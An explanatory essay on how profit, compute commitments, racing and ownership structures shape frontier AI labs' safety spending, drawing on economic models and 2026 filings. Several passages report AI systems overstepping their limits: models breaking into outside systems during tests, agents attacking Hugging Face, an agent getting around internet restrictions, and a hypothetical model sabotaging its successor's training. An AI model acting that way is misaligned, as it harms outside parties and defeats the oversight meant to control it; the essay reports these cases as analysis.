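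Why there? Write *x* for Dunlin's speed spending, *s* for its safety spending and *q* for its chance of winning. An extra dollar of speed raises *q* by a proportion (1 − *q*) / *x*. Taking that dollar from safety lowers the chance of a safe model by a proportion 1 / *s*. These are equal when

*x* / *s* = 1 − *q*.

Dunlin does best when its ratio of speed spending to safety spending equals its chance of losing. If the labs are equal, that chance is one half, so Dunlin's best split is $1 on speed for every $2 on safety, whatever the size of their budgets.

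If both budgets double to $600 million, each lab still has an even chance of winning, so each spends $200 million on speed and $400 million on safety. The safety share stays at two thirds, and so does the chance of a safe winner.

If only Dunlin has twice as much to spend, it spends about $171 million on speed and $429 million on safety, while Sanderling spends $113 million and $187 million. Dunlin wins 60 percent of the time. The share it spends on safety rises to 72 percent because it has a lead to protect, and Sanderling's falls to 62 percent because it is behind. The chance that the winner's model is unsafe falls only from 33 to 32 percent.

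Like Sanderling, people seem to develop AI less safely when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice paid more and moved the player ahead faster, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying.

The answer for Dunlin relied on the assumption that safety gets harder in proportion to speed. The table relaxes that assumption. In each block, the odds that a lab's model is safe equal the lab's safety spending, in hundreds of millions of dollars, divided by a measure of difficulty. That measure is 1 if difficulty doesn't rise with speed, speed spending if it rises in proportion, and speed spending squared if it rises faster. Odds of 2 mean a two-in-three chance that the model is safe.

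| How difficulty rises with speed | Budgets, Dunlin and Sanderling ($ million) | Dunlin's safety share | Sanderling's safety share | Chance the winner is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 300 and 300 | 46% | 46% | 42% |
| Not at all | 600 and 600 | 38% | 38% | 31% |
| Not at all | 600 and 300 | 44% | 41% | 33% |
| In step | 300 and 300 | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| In step | 600 and 600 | 67% | 67% | 33% |
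| In step | 600 and 300 | 72% | 62% | 32% |
| Faster | 300 and 300 | 74% | 74% | 21% |
| Faster | 600 and 600 | 80% | 80% | 22% |
| Faster | 600 and 300 | 82% | 72% | 21% |

Only changes within a block are meaningful, because the three assumptions start from different levels of risk. If difficulty never rises, doubling both budgets lowers the safety share but makes the race safer, because each lab's safety spending rises from $137 million to $227 million. If difficulty rises faster than speed, doubling both budgets raises the safety share to 80 percent but makes the race slightly more dangerous. A lab's safety share is therefore a poor guide to how safe the lab is, which is a problem for pledges stated as a share of compute or research spending.

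In this simplified example, the labs cannot borrow, save or pay dividends. They choose only once, and neither cares about harm to outsiders except when it also reduces the value of the prize.

### Dearer compute and the "safety tax"

The difficulty assumptions in the table are special cases of a model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Mckay Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023). The paper examines the price of compute, through which upstream profits affect the labs.

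Each lab buys compute at a price *r* per unit and divides it between performance and safety. If it puts *X*ₚ into performance and *X*ₛ into safety, it gets

performance *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*
safety *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* / *p*^*θ*

The constants *A* and *B* measure how productive the lab is. The exponents *α* and *β* set how quickly extra compute pays off; at one half, quadrupling compute doubles the result. The exponent *θ* matters most because it sets how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, which researchers call the safety tax. A lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and *s* is the odds that it does not cause a disaster. In the main version, any lab can cause a disaster, and all labs suffer if one does. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 1. Every lab pays for the compute it bought.

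Suppose a lab multiplies both uses of compute by the same factor *k*. Performance rises by a factor of *k*^*β*, which lowers the odds of safety by a factor of *k*^(*θβ*), while the extra safety compute raises them by a factor of *k*^*α*. The odds of safety are therefore multiplied by *k*^(*α* − *θβ*), so more compute for both uses makes a lab less safe if *θ* > *α* / *β*. Jensen and colleagues find that when the labs are identical, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely if *θ* > *α* / *β*, and more likely if *θ* is smaller.

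If *α* and *β* both equal one half, the dividing line is *θ* = 1. Suppose a lab's odds of safety start at 2, a probability of 67 percent, and cheap compute leads it to buy four times as much for each use. If *θ* is 2, the odds fall to 1, or 50 percent. If *θ* is one half, they rise to about 2.8, or 74 percent.

The effect of chipmakers' profits on safety therefore depends on how quickly safety gets harder as models improve. Nvidia makes an operating profit of 67 cents per dollar of sales, so labs, directly or through cloud providers, pay far more for chips than the chips cost to supply. If safety gets harder quickly, that margin makes the race safer by slowing every lab down, and a price war among chipmakers would make it less safe. If safety keeps pace, the margin deprives labs of compute that would have made them safer. People who argue that upstream rents harm safety assume that safety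 keeps pace, usually without defending the assumption.

The evidence on *θ* is limited. As an example of a possible safe case, Jensen and colleagues cite 2022 research in which training language models to be helpful and training them to be harmless improved similarly with model size. That is encouraging for problems like abusive answers, but it is much weaker evidence about models capable enough to conceal their aims, which testers may have to outwit.

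If a supplier lowers its price for only one lab, as it might for a lab it partly owns, safety can fall at first. The discount reliably improves safety only when it is so large that rivals can barely compete.

The model assumes that a lab can always buy as much compute as it finds worthwhile. Because no lab runs out of money, the model cannot be used to test the worry that a loss-making lab will cut its safety staff. It also assumes that no lab enters or leaves the race. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims numerically for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them.

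### How many rivals, and what each stands to keep

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people at most intellectual work. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of firms. The effect on risk reverses at a critical number, below which firms expect to gain from reaching AGI and above which they keep racing even though they expect to lose.

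In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three teach, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well try to win even if it expects the outcome to be bad. She and her co-authors think extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can then work on safety as well as capability. Profit would therefore help in an industry of two or three labs and could do harm in a crowded one. Nobody knows the critical number of firms for the actual industry, and it presumably depends on how dangerous the technology is.

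Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the reasons to hurry. Three labs each choose how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time, though it also means more months of exposure at each stage. In the central case a month of delay lowers the danger on balance. A lab accepts another month of delay if the cut in hazard, the running risk of catastrophe added up over the period, is at least

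*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*.

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less money is worth if it arrives a month later. If one body set the pace for all the labs, its threshold would be *r* alone. A competing lab multiplies *r* by *N* because it counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed creates. The last term reflects the contest for commercial leadership, where *κ* is how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning and *π* is the share of the industry's total value that comes with winning.

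With Gan's numbers, discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points a month, the hazard imposed on other labs 0.5 and the contest 7.5, for a threshold of about 8.3 percent. Gan then removes the causes and recalculates:

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 33% |
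| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing it after the hazard imposed on others has been removed closes only 39 percent, and the average of the two orders is 65 percent. Because each cause strengthens the other, no single percentage is the right one. The 75 percent is an input taken, like the length of the race, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25 percent, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. The ranking of the causes is therefore less certain than the table suggests.

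In Gan's model, profit affects the risk of catastrophe through *π*. Each lab has an ordinary business value *B*, which it keeps if there is no catastrophe, and the winner also gets a prize *Π*, so that *π* = *Π* / (*Π* + *N* × *B*). Doubling both the prize and every lab's ordinary value leaves *π* and the results unchanged. In the central case, the prize is three times *B* and *π* is 0.5. Tripling *B* while leaving the prize alone lowers *π* to 0.25. The labs then put only about 8 percent of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. If instead the prize grows until *π* reaches 0.75, the labs put 95 percent of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent.

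So steady income that a lab expects to keep even in second place makes it more patient, while the prospect of dominating the market makes it hurry. A stock market value of $2 trillion could reflect either, because investors pay both for the income they expect a lab to keep and for its chance of winning.

If a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Labs also respond to more safety work by racing harder, which offsets some of the benefit. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the risk falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if the labs also followed a common rule.

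The model's main weakness for a question about profit is that a lab's payoff does not include current sales. Labs serve customers, but they ignore that revenue when choosing their speed, and they do not choose their own safety share. Labs in the model also cannot spend their earnings on safety.

### When customers feel the accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* brings sales back into the analysis. The sales are made by travel agencies and other downstream firms that rent one provider's model. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm then adds its own safety training, and finally the firms compete. More training data makes accidents rarer, but each addition helps less than the last.

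When the provider does little, each firm trains on an amount of safety data equal to

(*β* × *b* × *A* / *λ*)^(1 / (1 + *β*)).

The paper's symbols do not match those in the compute model. Here, *b* is how costly accidents are, *λ* is the price of data, *β* is how quickly data reduces accidents, and *A* is how much profit a firm loses when its cost per sale goes up. The firm's bank balance is not a variable.

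Competition raises this spending above the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from the others, which is a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. With five firms, products halfway between unrelated and identical, and *β* equal to 1, the formulas imply that each firm's safety data is about 53 percent above the level that maximises combined profit. Competition favours whatever wins customers, and in the chatbot model that is safety. Labs in Gan's race also try to take business from one another, but doing so makes them less safe.

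More competition is not always better, though. With the same assumptions, going from two firms to five cuts each firm's safety data by about 17 percent. Nikita Tsoy, the paper's author, explains that competition lowers the firms' profits and so their ability to invest, but the equations put no limit on what firms can spend. Even a firm with plenty of money has a reason to spend less in a crowded market, because it sells less and so gains less from a lower cost per sale.

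The provider, which stands in for the frontier lab, may invest too little in safety because its work benefits every downstream firm but it collects only part of the value through fees. In one case, the firms pay by subscription and do some safety training themselves, the provider gets half the gains from each bargain, and its data is only moderately useful for the firms' own tasks (an exponent of one half in the model). The provider then trains on about a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. In the model, a lab that kept more of the value it created would do more safety work, which gives some support to the worry about who captures the profit. The lab would do more because safety earned it more, so a grant of the same amount, with fees unchanged, would not increase its safety work.

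In this model, higher compute prices raise the cost of each sale, so the firms sell less, and total safety investment falls or stays the same. High chip prices therefore probably make problems like toxic answers and bad legal advice somewhat worse. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, which the race models cover, and includes only one provider, so no lab is racing another. The firms are also identical, and AI never becomes good enough to drive any of them out of business.

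### Paying for safety with customers or with speed

A lab that decided to do more safety research would have to take the compute from other uses. In a companion paper on how a lab divides its compute, Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. In the model, a regulator sets the split, starting from 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers.

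If customers give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the race, and the lab moves the compute behind them into safety research, most of it early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a less alarming scenario. Profit would help here because a lab that serves fewer customers loses revenue, and one with a healthy margin can bear the loss for longer. But the regulator makes this choice in the model, so the result does not imply that a profitable lab would make it voluntarily.

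Slowing capability research also delays the day when the finished system is ready and the compute used to build it becomes available to customers. Taking compute for safety from customers is therefore usually cheaper than taking it from capability research, if customers can use all of the compute as soon as it is available. The reverse is true when capability research takes more than about 64 percent of a lab's compute. Gan calculates from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of its compute spending, leaving at least 73 percent for everything else. For a lab like that, building the next model more slowly is the cheaper way to pay for safety. Its customers keep their service and its current revenue is unaffected, but it gives up some of its lead over its rivals.

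## How losses and compute commitments press labs to earn quickly

AI labs commit to buying compute long before they know what they will sell, whereas the economic models assume they buy it as needed. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, and several of its contracts run into the 2030s. These contracts are the best support for the third premise, that firms losing money must earn quickly and will cut what does not sell.

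The premise is that a lab has fixed compute commitments, but many of its customers can leave at any time, and most of its sales come from its newest models. If a new model is late, the lab still has to pay its compute bills without the sales that were supposed to cover them. Managers then hurry the release or cut work that brings in no money, such as some safety research. Anthropic's accounts allow a check of every part of this argument except how managers respond.

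### The size of the bills

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they count different things. The narrowest total covers minimum purchases of compute and excludes leased equipment. It rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $266 billion six months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Press tallies near $800 billion, such as the New York Times count cited by The Indian Express, include agreements that are still conditional. Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases was $895.4 billion at the end of September. About $214 billion of that is subject to cancellation rights or to conditions such as financing and permits, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The remaining $682 billion or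 so is on firmer terms.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion comes to $67.8 billion a year. At that pace, the commitments equal several years of sales:

| What the total includes | $ billion | Years of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum purchases, end of June 2026 | 266 | 3.9 |
| Minimum purchases, end of September 2026 | 314 | 4.6 |
| All commitments, without the conditional part | 682 | 10.1 |
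| New York Times tally | up to 807 | 11.9 |
| All commitments, end of September 2026 | 895 | 13.2 |

Anthropic's compute payments run to 2045, so their timing matters more than the total. Infobae reports that Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves about $378 billion due in a little over three years, or roughly $116 billion a year. Tom's Hardware got a similar figure, $103 billion a year, by averaging the five largest deals. Anthropic's revenue, at its current pace, is slightly less than next year's compute bill. It would have to grow to about 1.7 times its current level to cover the average annual bill for the three years after that, and Anthropic also has to pay staff and partners.

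That target is demanding but not absurd. Two more quarters of growth at the third quarter's rate of 47 percent would exceed it, though growth had slowed to that rate from 144 percent the quarter before. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects Anthropic to make a profit for a quarter or two and then return to losses.

OpenAI's position looks tighter. In late 2025, Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* put OpenAI's cloud commitments at $1.4 trillion. In October 2026 a source told Reuters that the company's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. The commitments would equal 28 years of revenue at that rate, though the $1.4 trillion figure is a year old and may include options.

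### What a late model costs

Commitments of this kind magnify both good and bad results. Anthropic had paid in advance for a fixed amount of capacity, so the surge in sales in the second quarter of 2026 produced its only operating profit of the year so far. If sales fall short, the same fixed cost would hurt its results. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half came from customers who pay by use, and many of them can use less.

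If Anthropic's next model were late and its revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, it would be about $5 billion short for each quarter of delay. Next year's compute bill averages $17.5 billion a quarter, and its other costs, apart from stock pay and the donation charge, came to about $4.6 billion in the third quarter. With roughly $200 billion in hand after its listing, Anthropic could afford several late models.

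If Anthropic's revenue never grew again, larger bills in later years would widen its shortfall to about $17 billion a quarter, and its money would run out in 2030. This estimate is crude because it assumes that every scheduled payment is firm and that Anthropic neither raises more money nor renegotiates. Still, it suggests that the contracts put strong pressure on Anthropic to stay near the front of the field for years, but little pressure to meet any single release date.

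Some financing terms add to the pressure to earn quickly. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of notes to a supplier to cover lease payments, and the interest rate rises from 9 to 13 percent if its revenue fails to meet agreed conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If it issued all of the notes, failing to meet the conditions would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest.

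A lab that has paid for more compute than it can sell can give the surplus to safety researchers at almost no extra cost. Anthropic has had no surplus so far, because its customers want more compute than it has.

### What the payer notices

A lab that needs revenue quickly will favour the safety work its paying customers notice. Dario Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)). He was describing his own product, but businesses do have a reason to want such models, since a company that deploys a model has to answer for its mistakes. However, Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) argues that several models do most business tasks equally well, so customers choose the cheapest. If so,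 further safety work earns a lab little once its model is reliable enough for the job.

A lab that charges by use earns more the longer an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) keeps working. This gives it an incentive to encourage long unattended tasks, which are also the hardest for people to supervise.

Enforcing its own rules can also cost a lab money. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than its operating loss of about $1.3 billion over the same period. Some of those customers may have broken only commercial rules unrelated to danger. Anthropic says it keeps earning from such customers while it investigates them, and then restricts or blocks them.

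Some customers want fewer safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its rules against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The refusal is evidence of some willingness to lose sales, but the direct loss was small because government contracts brought in less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic warns that the dispute could also put off commercial customers.

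OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said advertising would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. It also promised that advertisements would not influence answers and that it would not sell users' conversations to advertisers. OpenAI's losses gave it an obvious second reason to sell advertisements, since serving free users cost it roughly $3.5 billion in 2025.

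Advertisers pay for attention and don't want to appear beside offensive content. Depending on them gives a lab good reason to prevent abusive or lurid answers, less reason to discourage users from relying too much on a chatbot, and no reason to study whether a model conceals its aims. OpenAI's promises address the most direct conflict, between serving advertisers and answering honestly, but not the incentive to keep users chatting.

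When a lab uses a model privately, it is its own customer. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The lab suffers if that code fails, so it will check that the code works. But if a model quietly sabotages the training of its successor and the result harms everyone else, the lab suffers only a small part of the harm. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have its models improve later models, and that it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. On that reading, the company is in the greatest hurry to expand the use that gets the least outside scrutiny.

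### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Critics who think commercial pressure is eroding safety most often cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

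Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and the second includes security strong enough to stop governments with skilled hackers from stealing a model. Anthropic also committed to publishing regular reports on its models' risks and a list of nonbinding safety goals on which it will grade itself.

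Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, particularly in biology, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. It also said that governments had done little and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest security. Its main argument was that if a careful lab stops alone, the least careful labs set the pace and the careful lab loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

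None of these reasons involves losses or compute bills, but that is weak evidence, since a company would rather blame its rivals than its finances. The terms of the policy are better evidence. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, provided that it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is close to the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows and money plays no part. Version 3.4 also took effect just after Anthropic's one profitable quarter and did not restore the old promise, though a single quarter is limited evidence.

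In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, such a release would have drawn public scrutiny, and an actual pause would have credibly warned everyone else. They also ask why Anthropic did not commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. That commitment would have been worthwhile whatever rivals did, but a company worried about money would be reluctant to make it, so its absence is the strongest hint that the budget mattered too.

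Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that the earlier policy already had an escape clause, broadened in the second version, that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a threshold without equivalent ones. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid concluding that a model had crossed a threshold, since that conclusion would trigger expensive measures. Williams and Freund came to think that an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company would not keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also appreciated the honesty but was harsher about the substance. He thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard barriers and now relies on its own judgement that the benefits exceed the risks.

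Anthropic clarified in April that it may still pause in cases the policy does not cover, but nobody outside the company can make it do so.

### Pauses in 2026 and what they cost

Within months of the change, both leading investor-funded labs stopped some of their work. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. It also suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model learns by trial and reward. Four of its models had broken into real outside systems during tests that a contractor had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

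After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The Los Angeles Times attributed the decision to poor results in safety evaluations.

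As a rough ceiling, such a delay could move a lab's whole sales curve back, so a one-month delay would lose the lab a month of the growth it would have had. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by about $21.6 billion between the second and third quarters. At that rate, a month's delay would cost one-twelfth of the rise, or $1.8 billion, in each quarter of similar growth until the lab caught up. OpenAI told investors that it expected its annualised revenue to grow from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of 2026. On that forecast, a two-week delay would cost about $0.8 billion and a month's delay about $1.7 billion.

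Actual losses were probably smaller, because existing models kept selling and much of the growth didn't depend on the delayed work. The upper estimate for Anthropic is only about 1 percent of its cash, but three times its third-quarter operating loss. The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to estimate because OpenAI has not said when, or whether, it will release the model.

OpenAI was losing money heavily and still stopped training its most capable models, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a loss-making lab will always put speed first. The pause is weaker evidence that the lab was willing to make sacrifices for the public, because its models had attacked another company and continuing could have brought lawsuits and tougher regulation. OpenAI also had a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on sale from September, so it could delay the successor at less cost. Anthropic's delay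 protected its trade secrets as well as the public.

### Losses or rivalry?

The records of Google and Meta suggest that labs with profitable parents hurry about as much as labs that lose money, which is evidence against losses being the cause. Alphabet, Google's parent, made a net profit of about $60 billion in 2022. When ChatGPT appeared late that year, Google declared an internal emergency, and the New York Times reported in January 2023 that it planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in releasing AI products. NPR reported in 2025 that Meta, also very profitable, planned to automate up to 90 percent of its reviews of privacy and social risks so that its teams could launch products faster. Meta said that people would still handle new and complex cases.

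Labs' written safety policies also take competitors into account. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) reserves its strictest response for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which leaves room to continue if a rival's model already poses the same danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. All three policies came before Anthropic's change of February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

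Firms with very different finances therefore wrote similar exceptions, as one would expect if rivalry were the main cause. OpenAI's behaviour in late 2025 also fits this explanation. After Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" and the company paused work on advertising and shopping tools to focus on improving ChatGPT. A lab desperate for income would be unlikely to delay a new source of it unless it thought falling behind was worse.

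Losses and rivalry are hard to separate completely, because rivalry causes many of the costs. Labs book compute years ahead partly because they fear a competitor will get it first. They also spend heavily on the next model, as Dunlin did, to keep up with rivals.

A lab's finances affect how long it can pause releases. Google could go a year without a new flagship model and pay its bills from search advertising. Anthropic depends on new models for most of its revenue, and its compute bills are about to grow. The events of 2026 suggest that it can afford a pause of a month or two, but it might not be able to afford a year's pause while its rivals kept releasing models. So far, no lab has had to choose between a pause that long and staying solvent.

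### Public shareholders

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 raised money it never has to repay, which should reduce the pressure to earn quickly, but it also brought in shareholders who expect results. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* argues that a public company must deliver predictable growth and profit under scrutiny. Anthropic already has a high target to meet, since Observer reports that it forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. It made that forecast to support its valuation, so its share price will probably fall if it misses.

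The new shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust that elects most of the board, so they influence Anthropic mainly through the share price. The company has 1.77 billion stock options outstanding, so a falling price would make it harder to keep researchers, including those who work on safety. It would also make it more expensive to raise money for the bills of 2028 to 2030.

Shareholders may also want some kinds of safety. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question for investors is what model misbehaviour means for a lab's ability to grow. Now that Anthropic is listed, its share price can show how investors react to a break-in by one of its models. Listing also forces companies to disclose business risks. The public learned about the month-long training delay from Anthropic's filing, where the company had to include it among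 those risks.

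## Ownership structures meant to protect safety from investors

If shareholders in an ordinary company think it spends too much on safety, they can elect new directors, who can appoint new managers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted legal structures that limit this power. Some parts protect managers who want to spend on safety from investors who object. Others are supposed to let an outside body insist on safety when the managers would rather sell the product. Protecting willing managers is easier because they already run the company.

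### Anthropic's five classes of share

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance profit against its public purpose. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can be generous, but they must connect that generosity to shareholders' long-run interests. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, because the two men who controlled the company had adopted the defence to preserve a community-minded culture against a minority shareholder, eBay. Directors of a public benefit corporation are better able to defend themselves against that kind of complaint because they can point to the company's public purpose.

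Only shareholders can enforce the balance, however, so members of the public cannot use this law to hold Anthropic to its purpose. At a listed company, the plaintiffs need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. To win, they must show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest, or did something no sensible person would approve. The law therefore does little to make a board choose safety, though it protects one that does.

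The votes are divided among five classes of stock, which Anthropic describes on the cover of its prospectus:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One vote per share, 49.9% of general votes in total |
| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| F | A company run by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
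| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

Only class A and class N shares carry a claim on the company's profits. General votes cover matters put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of directors the trust does not choose.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and come from fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Most trusts serve named beneficiaries, but this one exists to pursue a purpose, its designers explained in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). At first the trust could elect one of the company's five directors, and that number rose in stages to a majority. It also receives advance notice of certain major board actions. The trustees choose their successors, though Anthropic's executives picked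 the first five, according to a comment quoted under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong.

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can decide (Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*). By Financial Express's figures, each founder owns about 3.2 percent of Class A after the listing, and together they own roughly 22 percent. With the Class F share, they hold about 61 percent of the voting power. The arrangement lasts until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. After that, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

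### Who can overrule the trust

The 2023 terms of Anthropic's trust let a supermajority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. Its designers called this power a failsafe, while *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls it a "kill switch". The LessWrong post objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell how many investors a change would require. It also noted that groups of large, long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement.

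A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found stronger protection in the company's charter as it stood before the listing. While the Class T stock existed, Anthropic could not strip its holder of power, and only the trust could convert the stock. This may be compatible with the earlier finding, because the charter protected the stock, but anyone able to rewrite the trust agreement could change how the trustees were allowed to use it.

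Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's 2026 prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Outside investors cannot assemble a majority of general votes without the founders, so on this reading the trust's survival after the listing depends more on the people who work at Anthropic than on those who finance it. This makes the trust safer from outside investors but leaves it exposed to the managers it is supposed to supervise, since the founders include the chief executive, the president and several senior scientists.

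Employees could act as a check on the founders, but they have money at stake too. A survey in the Harvard Law Review, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes staff paid in equity as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about a company's social mission. Anthropic's staff may be unusually committed to its purpose, but a decision that halved the share price would still cost many of them more than it would cost any trustee.

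### OpenAI from the profit cap to the Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders to satisfy. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and later investors had lower caps. A $10 million investment in the first round could return at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to pursue the mission, and investors elected none of its members.

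OpenAI's cap on investor returns would have mattered if the company had become extremely profitable. Before then, it did little to encourage caution, because an investor far below a hundredfold return wants growth as much as one with no cap. The board was the only real day-to-day restraint.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many also stood to lose money, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and only one of the directors who had removed him kept a seat.

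The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but a company without staff or funding would have been no use to their mission. Nobody had to amend the charter, win a lawsuit or outvote them to get the decision reversed.

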